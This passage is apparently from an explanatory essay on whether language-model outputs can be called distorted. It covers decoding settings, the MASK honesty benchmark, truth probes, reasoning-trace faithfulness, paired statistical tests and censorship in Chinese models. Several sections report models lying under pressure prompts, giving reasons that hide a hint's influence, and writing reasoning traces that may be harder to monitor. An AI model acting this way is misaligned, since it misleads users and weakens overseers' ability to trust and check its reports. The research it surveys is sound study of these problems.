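### Is temperature 1 the natural setting?

Mathematically, temperature 1 is a good candidate for the natural setting, because it leaves the trained model's probabilities unchanged. A base model sampled at this temperature therefore gives answers in roughly the proportions found in its training text.

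The claim is much weaker after post-training, because training can have the same effect as a change in temperature. Temperature 1 then refers to whatever scale the last stage of training left. Suppose a company starts from the imaginary base model and uses a reward equal to the logarithm of each answer's existing probability, with β, the penalty for moving away from the base model, set to 1. The formula for the best possible result of reward training then squares each probability and rescales the results, so the new model gives Sydney 0.60, Canberra 0.38 and Melbourne 0.02. Running the new model at temperature 1 is the same as running the old one at 0.5. No company would choose this exact reward, but any reward that tends to favour answers that are already likely pushes in the same direction.

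Temperature 1 also doesn't give us a single answer. Two users who receive "Sydney" and "Canberra" have both received an equally faithful sample.

### Is the top answer the natural one?

Greedy decoding gives a single answer. If a model's probabilities are a good guide to the truth, it is also the best rule for getting the answer most likely to be right. But on the Australia question it is always wrong, while sampling at temperature 1 is right 40% of the time.

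Greedy decoding also hides how close the probabilities were. It prints "Sydney" whether the model gives that word a probability of 0.5 or 0.99. If a model gives "yes" 0.51 and "no" 0.49 on a disputed political question, greedy decoding prints "yes" to everyone who asks, which makes a slight preference look like certainty.

The program chooses one token at a time, so it is unclear which answer is the top one. Suppose a different imaginary model can begin with "It's" (probability 0.6) or reply with just "Canberra" (0.4). After "It's", it gives Sydney 0.4, Canberra 0.35 and Melbourne 0.25. Greedy decoding takes "It's" and then "Sydney", a reply with a probability of only 0.24. The one-word reply "Canberra" is more probable, and counting both phrasings, 61% of sampled replies name Canberra.

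A program could search for the most probable complete text, but that text may look nothing like what the model usually writes. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every flip. Yet about 97% of the time, 100 flips produce between 50 and 70 heads, and the all-heads sequence practically never occurs. Similarly, almost every long reply sampled from a model includes some less likely words, and the most probable text may include none. Lin makes the related argument that language models can produce more than the average of the internet, and that bland output is a product choice that different prompts or sampling settings would change.

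### Different replies at temperature 0

On shared servers, greedy decoding often produces different texts from the same prompt, though it should produce the same one every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes asking a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

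The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the computer rounds the first sum, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch can change the order of addition. The resulting differences are usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one is more likely, and the model then continues from a different text.

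Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of the rewritten operations took 42 seconds instead of 26. Repeatability is very useful for comparing two versions of a model because it removes a source of difference unrelated to either. But another fixed order of addition might produce a different text just as consistently, so repeatability doesn't show that a text is the model's true answer.

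On an ordinary server, two different replies at temperature 0 may reflect only how many other people were using the service at the time.

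## Can an output misstate what the model itself represents as true?

Prompts and decoding rules act on a finished model from outside, so perhaps the unaltered answer is the one the model internally represents as true. On this view, an assistant that represents Canberra as Australia's capital but prints "Sydney" has produced a distorted output, regardless of what the base model, or the assistant with an empty system prompt, would have printed.

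Comparing an output with what the model represents as true requires only one set of weights, but it also requires a way to find out what the model represents. Researchers can question the model when nothing pressures it to mislead, examine its internal activity, or read the reasoning it writes before it answers. There is good evidence that models sometimes assert what they would otherwise deny. But training and prompting have already shaped any answer these methods find.

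### Telling lies from mistakes

Some tests that developers have presented as measures of honesty count correct answers, so a more accurate model appears more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead compared each model's statements with its own answers elsewhere.

Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The team asks the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and adds two related questions if it is a yes-or-no proposition. If all the answers are consistent, the team treats them as the model's belief, B. Otherwise, it records no belief.

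In a separate conversation, the model gets a "pressure prompt" that sets honesty against another goal, such as writing a flattering press statement. Another language model identifies the answer the reply asserts, called the statement, S. If S differs from B, the reply counts as a lie. The real poverty rate affects only the accuracy score, which compares B with the facts.

Lying normally also requires an intention to mislead. The team didn't measure intention, but wrote scenarios in which a false reply could plausibly deceive someone and left out obvious fiction. They also ignored omissions. Their hand labels for 150 examples matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

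| Model | Share of examples with a lie |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |

These rates don't describe ordinary use. Scale Labs, which developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, reports on its *MASK* leaderboard that contributors wrote the pressure prompts adversarially against seven existing models, so the prompts over-represent situations in which models of that period gave in to pressure.

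Still, ignorance does not explain most of the lies. After GPT-4o had answered the pressure prompts, the team asked it whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its answers matched the test's classification 83.6% of the time, excluding evasive replies.

*The MASK Benchmark* reports that models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). In an online post about the paper, the team says other versions of the honesty measure give weaker correlations, so they are confident only that honesty doesn't improve with scale.

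### Recent scores

Scores have risen a lot since then, though not steadily. Scale Labs ranks models by the percentage of examples in which they don't lie. On its 500 private examples, scores range from about 42 to 96. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72, or 82 when it reasons first, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95 with reasoning. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of one of Anthropic's reports, lists 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

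Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) described the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, the model more often obeyed system prompts that told it to assert things it knew to be false.

A high score doesn't mean that a model usually states its belief. Evasions and missing beliefs also count as not lying, and Scale Labs puts them at roughly 25% to 35% of responses. Suppose a model lies in 25 examples out of 100, for a score of 75. If its neutral answers became erratic in 10 of those 25, those 10 would be scored as missing beliefs instead of lies. Its score would rise to 85, although it would still make the same false statements under pressure.

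The score also depends on what counts as a lie. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* gives a deception rate on MASK of 43% for Grok 4 and 49% and 46% for the two versions of Grok 4.1. The rate rose despite the honesty training described in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). By April 2026, xAI had moved to a modified version of the test, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports dishonesty rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6, using grading that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. Both the models and the grading had changed, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models.

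The new grading is defensible, since an actor's lines aren't lies. But the person reading the reply may not know about the role. For example, a shop's system prompt might tell a chatbot to play a cheerful salesperson and say that a heater has never had a safety recall, and the customer wouldn't know that this is a performance.

### Is the neutral answer neutral?

The "belief" that MASK records is itself the model's answer to a prompt, so a critic can fairly say that the test compares two prompted outputs and treats one as the real one.

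The best reply is that a belief should show up in many different answers. Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that believes Paris is the capital of France. It will say so if asked, and it will direct a traveller in the south of France to Paris if they ask the way to the capital. One answer could be an accident of wording, but when answers to many different prompts reflect the same fact, the most likely explanation is that the model represents that fact in some stable way.

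MASK checks this only lightly. Suppose an assistant answers the Australia question with the imaginary base model's probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Three sampled answers will agree 19% of the time (0.5³ + 0.4³ + 0.1³), so the test will usually, and correctly, find no belief. But all three will be "Sydney" 12.5% of the time, and the test would then record a belief that the model doesn't stably hold, unless further questions exposed the inconsistency.

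Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a much harder check. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for three judgements of probability and 13 decisions. They then assumed that a single number z, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For decisions, the formula was

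log-odds of acting = a + b × (log-odds of z)

with b positive, so that a stronger belief makes the action more likely. If the model has no coherent belief, a value of z inferred from some of its answers shouldn't predict the others.

Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. One prompt might tell the model to act if the probability p of an event is above a third. Another might offer a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. That bet is worth taking when 2p − (1 − p) is above zero, which is also when p is above a third.

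The inferred belief ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse, and often acted only at a higher probability when the problem was framed as a bet. For the best models, asking for a probability captured more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This supports MASK's approach, because it suggests that a direct neutral question is a reasonable way to measure what a capable model believes.

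However, a model's belief can differ between runs. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times without settling on a number, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If one run concludes that a player is probably the werewolf and another doesn't, the same accusation could be honest in the first and dishonest in the second.

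Checking for consistency also doesn't show where a belief came from. The version of Llama 2 that Waight and colleagues trained on scripted news denied that China is an autocracy. If a model repeats that denial whenever it is asked, both neutrally and under pressure, a test like MASK will score it as honest. Comparing outputs with beliefs can therefore detect a system prompt that makes a model contradict itself, but it will miss training that changes the belief along with the answer.

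### Reading truth from a model's activity

Researchers can also look inside the network while it processes a statement. At each layer, the network represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them. A *probe* is a simple formula that turns such a list into a score for truth, and it is fitted to statements that people have labelled true or false. Researchers usually apply it to the last token's list because, as *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) explains, the network has by then gathered information from the whole text.

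Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used an especially simple probe. They took 50 multiple-choice questions, ran each one through the model with its right answer and again with each wrong answer, and recorded the activity h at a layer roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. They then calculated

direction = average of [h(right answer) − average h(wrong answers)]

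over the 50 questions. To score a new answer, they multiplied its numbers by the matching numbers in the direction and added up the results.

Suppose h had only two numbers and averaged (0.8, 0.6) for right answers and (0.6, 0.8) for wrong ones. The direction would be the difference between these averages, (0.2, −0.2). A new answer with activity (0.96, 0.28) would score 0.136, while one with (0.28, 0.96) would score −0.136, so the probe would select the first.

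On a set of science questions, this method chose the right answer 66.5% of the time for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 44.4% for choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. Subtracting wrong answers was essential. With a blank in place of the wrong answers, the probe was right only 27.6% of the time, about as good as guessing among four options, because it had mostly learned to detect whether an answer was present.

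On TruthfulQA, answers selected using a direction fitted to that test were correct 72.1% to 81.2% of the time across models, compared with 28.7% to 39.5% for answers selected using the models' probabilities. Armstrong and colleagues first concluded that models contain more information about correctness than their outputs use, but the paper's newer title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, suggests that they mostly do not.

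The original comparison certainly favoured the probe, which had 50 labelled examples to learn from while the model had none. An answer's probability also depends on its phrasing, not only its content. And the probe could have learned a feature of the test rather than truth. True answers about superstitions often deny that anything happens, so a direction that tracked denial would do well on questions such as what happens if you break a mirror.

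A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Changing the model's internal activity is a better test. Ren and colleagues trained two Llama 2 models to shift their activity toward the pattern produced by honest instructions and away from the one produced by dishonest instructions. Honesty scores rose by 6.6% for the smaller model and 13.1% for the larger, so this activity affects what the models assert. However, a line in the system prompt asking for honesty had a similar effect, raising scores by 12.2% and 8.8% respectively.

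### True, or commonly said?

The main objection to truth probes is that they may track what people commonly say rather than what is true. For most facts the two coincide. "Paris is the capital of France" is both true and far more common than "Lyon is the capital of France", so a probe fitted to such sentences could learn either property. It might then give the false sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a high score because it is common.

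*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to take this seriously. The paper studies a tiny network trained on artificial texts that each make two claims, either both true or both false. If the first claim is true, the second probably is too, so a network that distinguishes true claims from false ones will predict the second with the right amount of confidence. The network develops a truth direction because it helps with predicting text. But in these texts each subject has one true attribute, which recurs, while the false ones are random. Popular errors in real text also recur, so a network that learned a truth direction this way might well represent "Sydney" as true.

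Probes can also learn much simpler shortcuts. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported directions that separate true from false statements and carry over to new subjects. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with a classifier that uses only the words. The probe for a 13-billion-parameter model, fitted to statements that one number is larger than another, got only 7% right on statements that one number is smaller. Accuracy that low suggests a systematic mistake, and is what we would expect from a probe that had learned whether the first number was bigger. The probe for a 70-billion-parameter model got 55%, barely better than chance.

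When Marks and Tegmark fitted the probes to both kinds of statement, the shortcut no longer worked. These probes got 97% right on Spanish–English translations, a different subject, while the words alone gave 49%. Something more general than wording must connect the two subjects.

Negation causes a similar problem. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) summarises work showing that probes fitted to affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and that describing both kinds of statement requires at least two directions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that some models have no consistent truth direction, though more capable models are more likely to have one.

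*Social Priors* (2026) comes closest to testing the objection itself. The researchers fitted a probe once, on an unmodified Qwen3 model, using statements about cities and translations and their negations. They then applied the same probe to versions of the model trained on text about four different "worlds". In every version, the probe scored a true statement about ordinary facts higher than a false one at least 94% of the time. In all 12 cases the researchers could test, negating the claims about the worlds lowered the scores for claims the version had learned and raised them for claims it had reason to reject.

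The general web hadn't changed between these versions, so the probe can't simply have been tracking what people commonly say there. It may still have been tracking the claims in each version's own training text. It isn't clear that what a model represents as true differs from those claims, unless the model can work out that some of them are wrong.

The hard cases are questions on which the text is mostly wrong. In their original results, Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction fitted to science questions worked on similar questions but not on TruthfulQA, where the popular answer is false. In two of the three models compared, this direction was almost perpendicular to the one fitted to TruthfulQA. Different question styles could explain some of this, but a probe checked only on ordinary facts is poor evidence that a model "knew" a popular answer was false.

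### The reasoning trace

Many recent models write out a long piece of reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. When OpenAI released o1, its first such model, it came close to describing the trace as an unaltered output. The company hoped to monitor the trace for signs of manipulation, and didn't want the model to learn to keep such signs out. OpenAI wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that the model needs "freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form", so the company could not train the trace to comply with its policies or please users.

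"Unaltered" here means free of one kind of training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the trace more productive, so the trace was very different from anything a base model would write. The same post recommends "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought" as a way to teach values. This is hard to reconcile with the promise, unless OpenAI meant that it taught the model to reason about its rules but didn't penalise traces for revealing a wish to break them. Users couldn't check this because they saw only a model-written summary of the trace.

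A trace may leave out what drove the answer even if nobody has trained it to look good. Researchers test this with misleading hints like those in the sycophancy experiments. If a remark that an expert favours option C makes the model switch to C, a faithful trace should mention the remark.

Reasoning traces mention hints much more often than answers do. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) finds hint-related keywords in 87.5% of open-weight reasoning models' traces but only 28.6% of their answers. In *Lie to Me* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its traces and none of its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 97.8% of traces and 5.3% of answers.

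An answer that omits a hint isn't necessarily false, and MASK wouldn't count the omission as a lie. But if the answer gives another reason for choosing C, it misstates why the model chose it. The trace can reveal a misstatement that isn't detectable from the answer alone.

Traces aren't complete, though. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time. It also cites work with probes suggesting that models can settle on an answer early and then keep writing as if still undecided. A model can also mention a hint without admitting its influence, by noting what the expert said, claiming to ignore it and still choosing C.

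The measured rate also depends heavily on the judge. *Lie to Me* reports that one automated judge rated 69.7% of cases as faithful and another 82.6%. The gap was largest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that appeal to sycophancy.

Newer models may also be better at controlling what they write in their reasoning traces. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A trace is best treated as a second output. It is often more informative than the final answer, but a model that can control what it writes in a trace can also write a misleading one.

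### Do models have beliefs at all?

Some philosophers would say that looking for a model's beliefs is a mistake. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that language models are trained throughout to predict tokens, so any beliefs they have would be about which tokens tend to go together. On this view, a model cannot misrepresent a belief about the city of Canberra, because it could have beliefs only about the word "Canberra".

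The argument relies on too quick an inference from what a system is trained to do to what it represents. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but we have beliefs about rivers and tax law. The artificial texts about paired facts also show how a network can come to encode whether a statement is true purely because this helps it predict tokens. This shows that the training objective can't settle whether the network has beliefs, though it isn't enough to show that it does.

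Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by treating it as rational and attributing the belief to it. By this standard, Smolin and Wilder's results are evidence that the most capable models have beliefs, at least for the kinds of decision they tested. They don't claim to have settled the question, and a sceptic can accept all their predictions and still deny that the models believe anything. There is also evidence against treating models as rational. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that models responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence and became less confident when given irrelevant evidence.

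People who accept that there are beliefs still disagree about whether they belong to the weights, to one conversation, or to the character the model is playing. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account on which the Assistant persona has beliefs of its own. Who holds the beliefs affects what counts as dishonest. If a system prompt turns the Assistant into a salesperson who sincerely believes a heater is safe, the salesperson isn't lying, even if the same weights would call the heater dangerous in another conversation.

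Someone who only wants to know whether a system prompt distorted an answer can avoid most of this dispute. They can ask the same model about the heater in many neutral ways, record a stable answer, and check whether the system prompt reverses it. A reversal is a distortion relative to the model's own answers elsewhere, whether or not those answers count as beliefs. Calling it a lie requires both a belief and an intention to mislead, and MASK builds the intention into its scenarios without measuring it.

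## How can a claim of distortion be stated and tested?

People have shaped every output that might count as unaltered. This can easily lead to the conclusion that no output can be distorted, since calling one company's choices a distortion may seem to express only a preference for different choices.

Distortion can be measured without an unaltered output. Someone has to choose a kitchen scale's spring, print its dial and decide where zero goes, but we can still measure the scale's error. If a certified one-kilogram weight reads 1,040 grams, the scale is 40 grams out. If the same weight reads 1,090 grams after a repair, the repair made the scale worse. The first finding requires the certified weight, and the second also requires a reading from before the repair.

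"Shaped" describes how an answer came about, while "distorted" describes the effect of a particular change, judged against a standard. Editors shape every newspaper article, but an edit that introduces a misquotation still distorts the article.

The argument does work against someone who says that a company altered "the model's real answer" but can't say which version gave that answer. The scale example is also limited, because everyone agrees on what a kilogram is, while many questions people ask chatbots have no agreed answer. But this only restricts which claims we can test against the facts.

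### What a claim has to name

Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot on a licensed model and adds a line to its system prompt: "Promote Sydney whenever you can." A critic says the line distorts the chatbot's answers. Nobody can test that claim until the critic fills in six details:

| Part of the claim | In this example |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Adding the line about Sydney |
| Comparison version | The same model and system prompt without the line |
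| Questions | 200 factual questions about Australia, drawn at random from customers' questions |
| Decoding rule | The company's usual setting, temperature 1 |
| Standard | Answers that two people have checked against official sources |
| Size of the difference | The share of wrong answers rises by at least five percentage points |

Each detail keeps one side from skewing the test. Without a fixed comparison version, the company could compare its chatbot with an older, weaker model and report an improvement. If the critic could choose the questions after seeing the replies, they could make almost any chatbot appear distorted by picking a few that got bad answers.

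The test should use the decoding rule that customers get. A low temperature would make the replies less variable, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a statistical guide to testing language models, advises against adjusting the temperature for that purpose. The claim should also state the size of the difference, because almost any two versions differ slightly, and a large enough test will detect even a trivial difference.

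### Measuring the shift and the change in error

Let p₀(y|x) be the probability that the comparison version gives answer y to question x, and p₁(y|x) the probability after the intervention. Different phrasings of the same answer count as one y. For N questions,

shift = (1/N) Σₓ ½ Σᵧ |p₁(y|x) − p₀(y|x)|

The total variation distance between two versions of a model on a question is the share of probability that has to move to turn one version's distribution of answers into the other's. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. KL divergence could also measure the difference, but it becomes infinite if the changed version gives an answer that the comparison version never gives.

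The second formula needs a standard. Let e(y,x) be the error in answer y, with 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Then

change in error = (1/N) Σₓ Σᵧ [p₁(y|x) − p₀(y|x)] × e(y,x)

A positive result means the intervention moved answers away from the standard. Because e lies between 0 and 1, the error can't rise or fall by more than the shift. A small shift therefore limits how much the error can increase, though a large shift can also reduce it.

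Suppose the chatbot without the extra line has the imaginary base model's probabilities of 0.5 for Sydney, 0.4 for Canberra and 0.1 for Melbourne. The line might change them in any of these ways:

| Result | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Shift | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift, lower error | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Small shift, higher error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.03 | +0.03 |
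| Large shift, lower error | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Large shift, higher error | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.30 |

Only the two results with higher error are distortions by this standard. A large shift can leave the error unchanged. If the line moved 0.4 of the probability from Sydney to Melbourne, the shift would be 0.40, but customers would get the wrong capital as often as before.

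A distortion can be serious even when the average shift is small. If an intervention reverses the answers to 10 questions out of 1,000 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average shift is 0.01. Political censorship could easily produce this result on a general knowledge test, so the questions need to cover the topics the claim is about.

### A paired test on 200 questions

The tester asks both versions of the travel chatbot the same 200 questions, and gets these invented results:

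| | Right with the line | Wrong with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the line | 130 | 26 |
| Wrong without the line | 10 | 34 |

The chatbot got 156 questions right without the line and 140 with it, so its error rate rose from 22% to 30%. To see how much of this rise could be chance, we can score each question +1 if the line turned a right answer wrong (26 questions), −1 if it turned a wrong answer right (10 questions), and 0 otherwise. The average score is (26 − 10)/200 = 0.08. The average squared score is 36/200 = 0.18, so the variance is 0.18 − 0.08² = 0.174. The standard error is √(0.174/200) = 0.029, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.029, or about 2.2 to 13.8 percentage points.

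The interval excludes zero, which is good evidence that the line made the answers worse. But the critic claimed a rise of at least five points, and the test can't rule out a rise of only three.

Pairing the replies by question narrows the interval because some questions are hard for both versions, and pairing removes that source of variation. If the tester had treated the two sets of replies as unrelated samples, the interval would have run from −0.6 to 16.6 points and included zero.

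At temperature 1, some answers will change even if the line does nothing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Suppose the tester runs the version without the line twice, and 20 questions change between right and wrong, 11 in one direction and 9 in the other. Chance then accounts for many of the 36 changes in the main test, but not for most of them going in the same direction. The null test is even more important for the shift, because random sampling makes two identical versions look different.

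The same paper describes positive controls, which check that a test detects an effect known to be there. The travel tester could add an instruction to give wrong answers and check that the error rate rises sharply. The paper also describes equivalence bounds, which set in advance how small a difference must be to count as none.

Equivalence bounds matter when a company claims that its intervention did no harm. Failing to find a difference in 50 questions doesn't show that the intervention was harmless, because the test may have been too small to detect one. If answers changed as often as in the example, the travel company would need about 1,700 questions to show that its line changes the error rate by less than two percentage points, even if the measured difference were zero.

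Results from too few questions can be misleading. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) screened models for whether they censored questions about China more than matched questions about Western countries. With 8 questions of each kind, the gap for the Chinese model Kimi-K2 was 88 percentage points; with 32 of each, it was 9 points. The gap for Baidu's ERNIE went from −50 points, apparently because it censored the Western questions more, to +74.

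### Wordings, repeated samples and graders

Suppose the travel tester asks each question in five wordings, giving 1,000 replies per version. These replies are not independent, since a chatbot that is wrong about the capital in one wording will probably be wrong in the others. Treating them as independent would narrow the interval to 5.4–10.6 points and seem to confirm the critic's claim. If all five wordings of a question always gave the same result, the correct interval would still be 2.2–13.8 points.

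The solution is to average the results for each question first, or to resample whole questions, as *A Calibrated Instrument* does. The mistake is common. That paper cites an analysis in which typical testing methods gave standard errors that were 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, cites cases where the correct standard error was more than three times the usual one.

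Repeatedly sampling answers to the same wording reduces the noise from random decoding, but not the uncertainty from having chosen these 200 questions rather than others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the two. On a set of 164 programming problems, averaging repeated answers reduced the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 percentage points to between 1 and 2.

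A person or, often, another language model also has to grade the replies. Random grading mistakes make a real difference harder to see. It is worse if the grader makes more mistakes on one version than on the other. Suppose both versions are wrong 20% of the time, and the grader catches every wrong answer. If it also rejects 5% of the first version's right answers and 15% of the second's, perhaps because the second is wordier, the measured error rates are 24% and 32%, and the eight-point difference comes entirely from the grader.

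An automatic grader can make more mistakes on text from one version of a model than on text from another. In Han's experiment with short Korean replies, agreement between two automatic checks for risk warnings ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 depending on which version wrote the text. Frank found that AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. A tester should therefore have people grade a random sample from each version, without telling them which version it came from, and use their grades to estimate the automatic grader's error rate for each version.

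### Omissions, refusals and framing

Marking answers right or wrong works for a question about the capital of Australia, but not for one about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A chatbot can refuse to answer, leave out the killings, or make them sound justified.

Refusals should be reported separately from right and wrong answers. Suppose one version answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. After an intervention, it refuses 30 and gets 63 of the other 70 right. Its error rate among the questions it answers has halved, from 20% to 10%, but users get 17 fewer right answers. Reporting only one of these results would be misleading. Dropping refusals also breaks the paired comparison, because the two versions are then graded on different sets of questions.

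In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) offer a practical method for measuring omissions. They had GPT-5.2 write questions on subjects that Chinese models tend to censor, selected 90 for the test and compiled more than 1,500 reference facts, or about 17 per question. They drew ten replies to each question. A grader set aside the refusals, then marked each of the question's facts as mentioned, not mentioned or contradicted in each remaining reply. Either the share of facts contradicted or the share missing can serve as e in the formula for the change in error, but the two are better reported separately.

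The reference facts came from another model, GPT-4.1-mini. The team kept only facts that appeared in at least 3 of its 20 replies to a question and that a third model had verified. If GPT-4.1-mini tends to omit a fact, a censored model isn't penalized for omitting it too. The team also selected the questions on which one Qwen model had been least accurate, so the scores don't measure how often Qwen is wrong about Chinese politics in general. Short replies mention fewer facts on any subject, so a tester needs to compare the omissions with those on questions that nobody has a reason to censor.

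Framing is the hardest to score because every sentence in a slanted reply may be true. Frank had an AI judge rate replies from 1 (neutral) to 5 (Chinese Communist Party talking points that deny established facts). He paired each question about China with a similar one about another country, for example matching Tiananmen with the 1970 Kent State shootings in the United States. All nine models scored about 1 on the non-Chinese questions, so violent subject matter alone doesn't explain the high scores on the Chinese ones. But the scores still depend on how one AI model rates neutrality. A tester could reduce this dependence by having people read the replies and then answer factual questions about the event.

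### Political censorship in Chinese models

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image. These rules are a good reason to suspect distortion. Researchers have tested for it with several kinds of comparison, which support different conclusions.

The simplest is to compare companies. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five others, generally in 100 separate conversations each. For questions in Chinese, the refusal rates were:

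| Model | Refusals |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five non-Chinese models | 0% to 2.8% |

About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models graded. In one fabrication, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The accuracy ratings agreed with human judgements only 83% of the time, so the refusal rates are stronger evidence.

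Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, before DeepSeek-R1 existed, so they can't have chosen them to make it fail. The gap between Chinese and other models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. But the comparison version is another company's product, with different training text, different post-training and perhaps different filters. Pan and Xu say they haven't shown that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, whose tested version came out before the rules took effect, refused least, but they say its academic origins could also explain this.

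A better comparison holds the model fixed and changes one detail of the question. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as expressing an opinion or organising a petition. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. In English, the models refused these shares:

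| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

For example, Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels. General caution can't explain a gap of 62 points between otherwise identical requests. The standard here is equal treatment. A developer could object that organising a petition is riskier in China, so a careful assistant should hesitate. The US models' gap of 23 points suggests that this objection may be partly right, but the Chinese models' gap is nearly three times as large.

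Liu and colleagues also compared companies, and the result was much weaker. Using 58 harmful political requests and 58 harmful non-political ones, they found that the difference in refusals between Chinese and US models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. When they reassigned the eight models to the two countries in every possible way, about 24% of the assignments gave a difference at least that large. Leaving out two of the US models reduced the 18.4-point figure to −0.9. With so few models, the result can depend on which companies are included.

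*InfoOps Bench* (2026) uses a similar control, comparing how often models help with harmless political claims and with claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. For ten of its nineteen models, the compliance rate was less than 10 percentage points lower for the China-critical claims. Claude Opus 5 helped with 83% of the China-critical claims and 70% of the harmless ones, so its refusals look like broad political caution rather than censorship on China's behalf.

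Counting only refusals can miss much of the problem. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the models deflected 23% of political requests without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. Frank reports that a 2025 model in Alibaba's Qwen family refused 25% of sensitive questions in Chinese and two 2026 models refused none, while the average slant of the answers rose from 4.83 to the maximum of 5.

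The fall in refusals is less certain than it sounds because there were only 16 questions, so 25% means four refusals. If each of four changed questions were equally likely to change in either direction, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. The models also differed in size. But all the Qwen models Frank tested in Chinese had slant scores above 4, including those that never refused, so an audit that counted only refusals would have passed some heavily slanted models.

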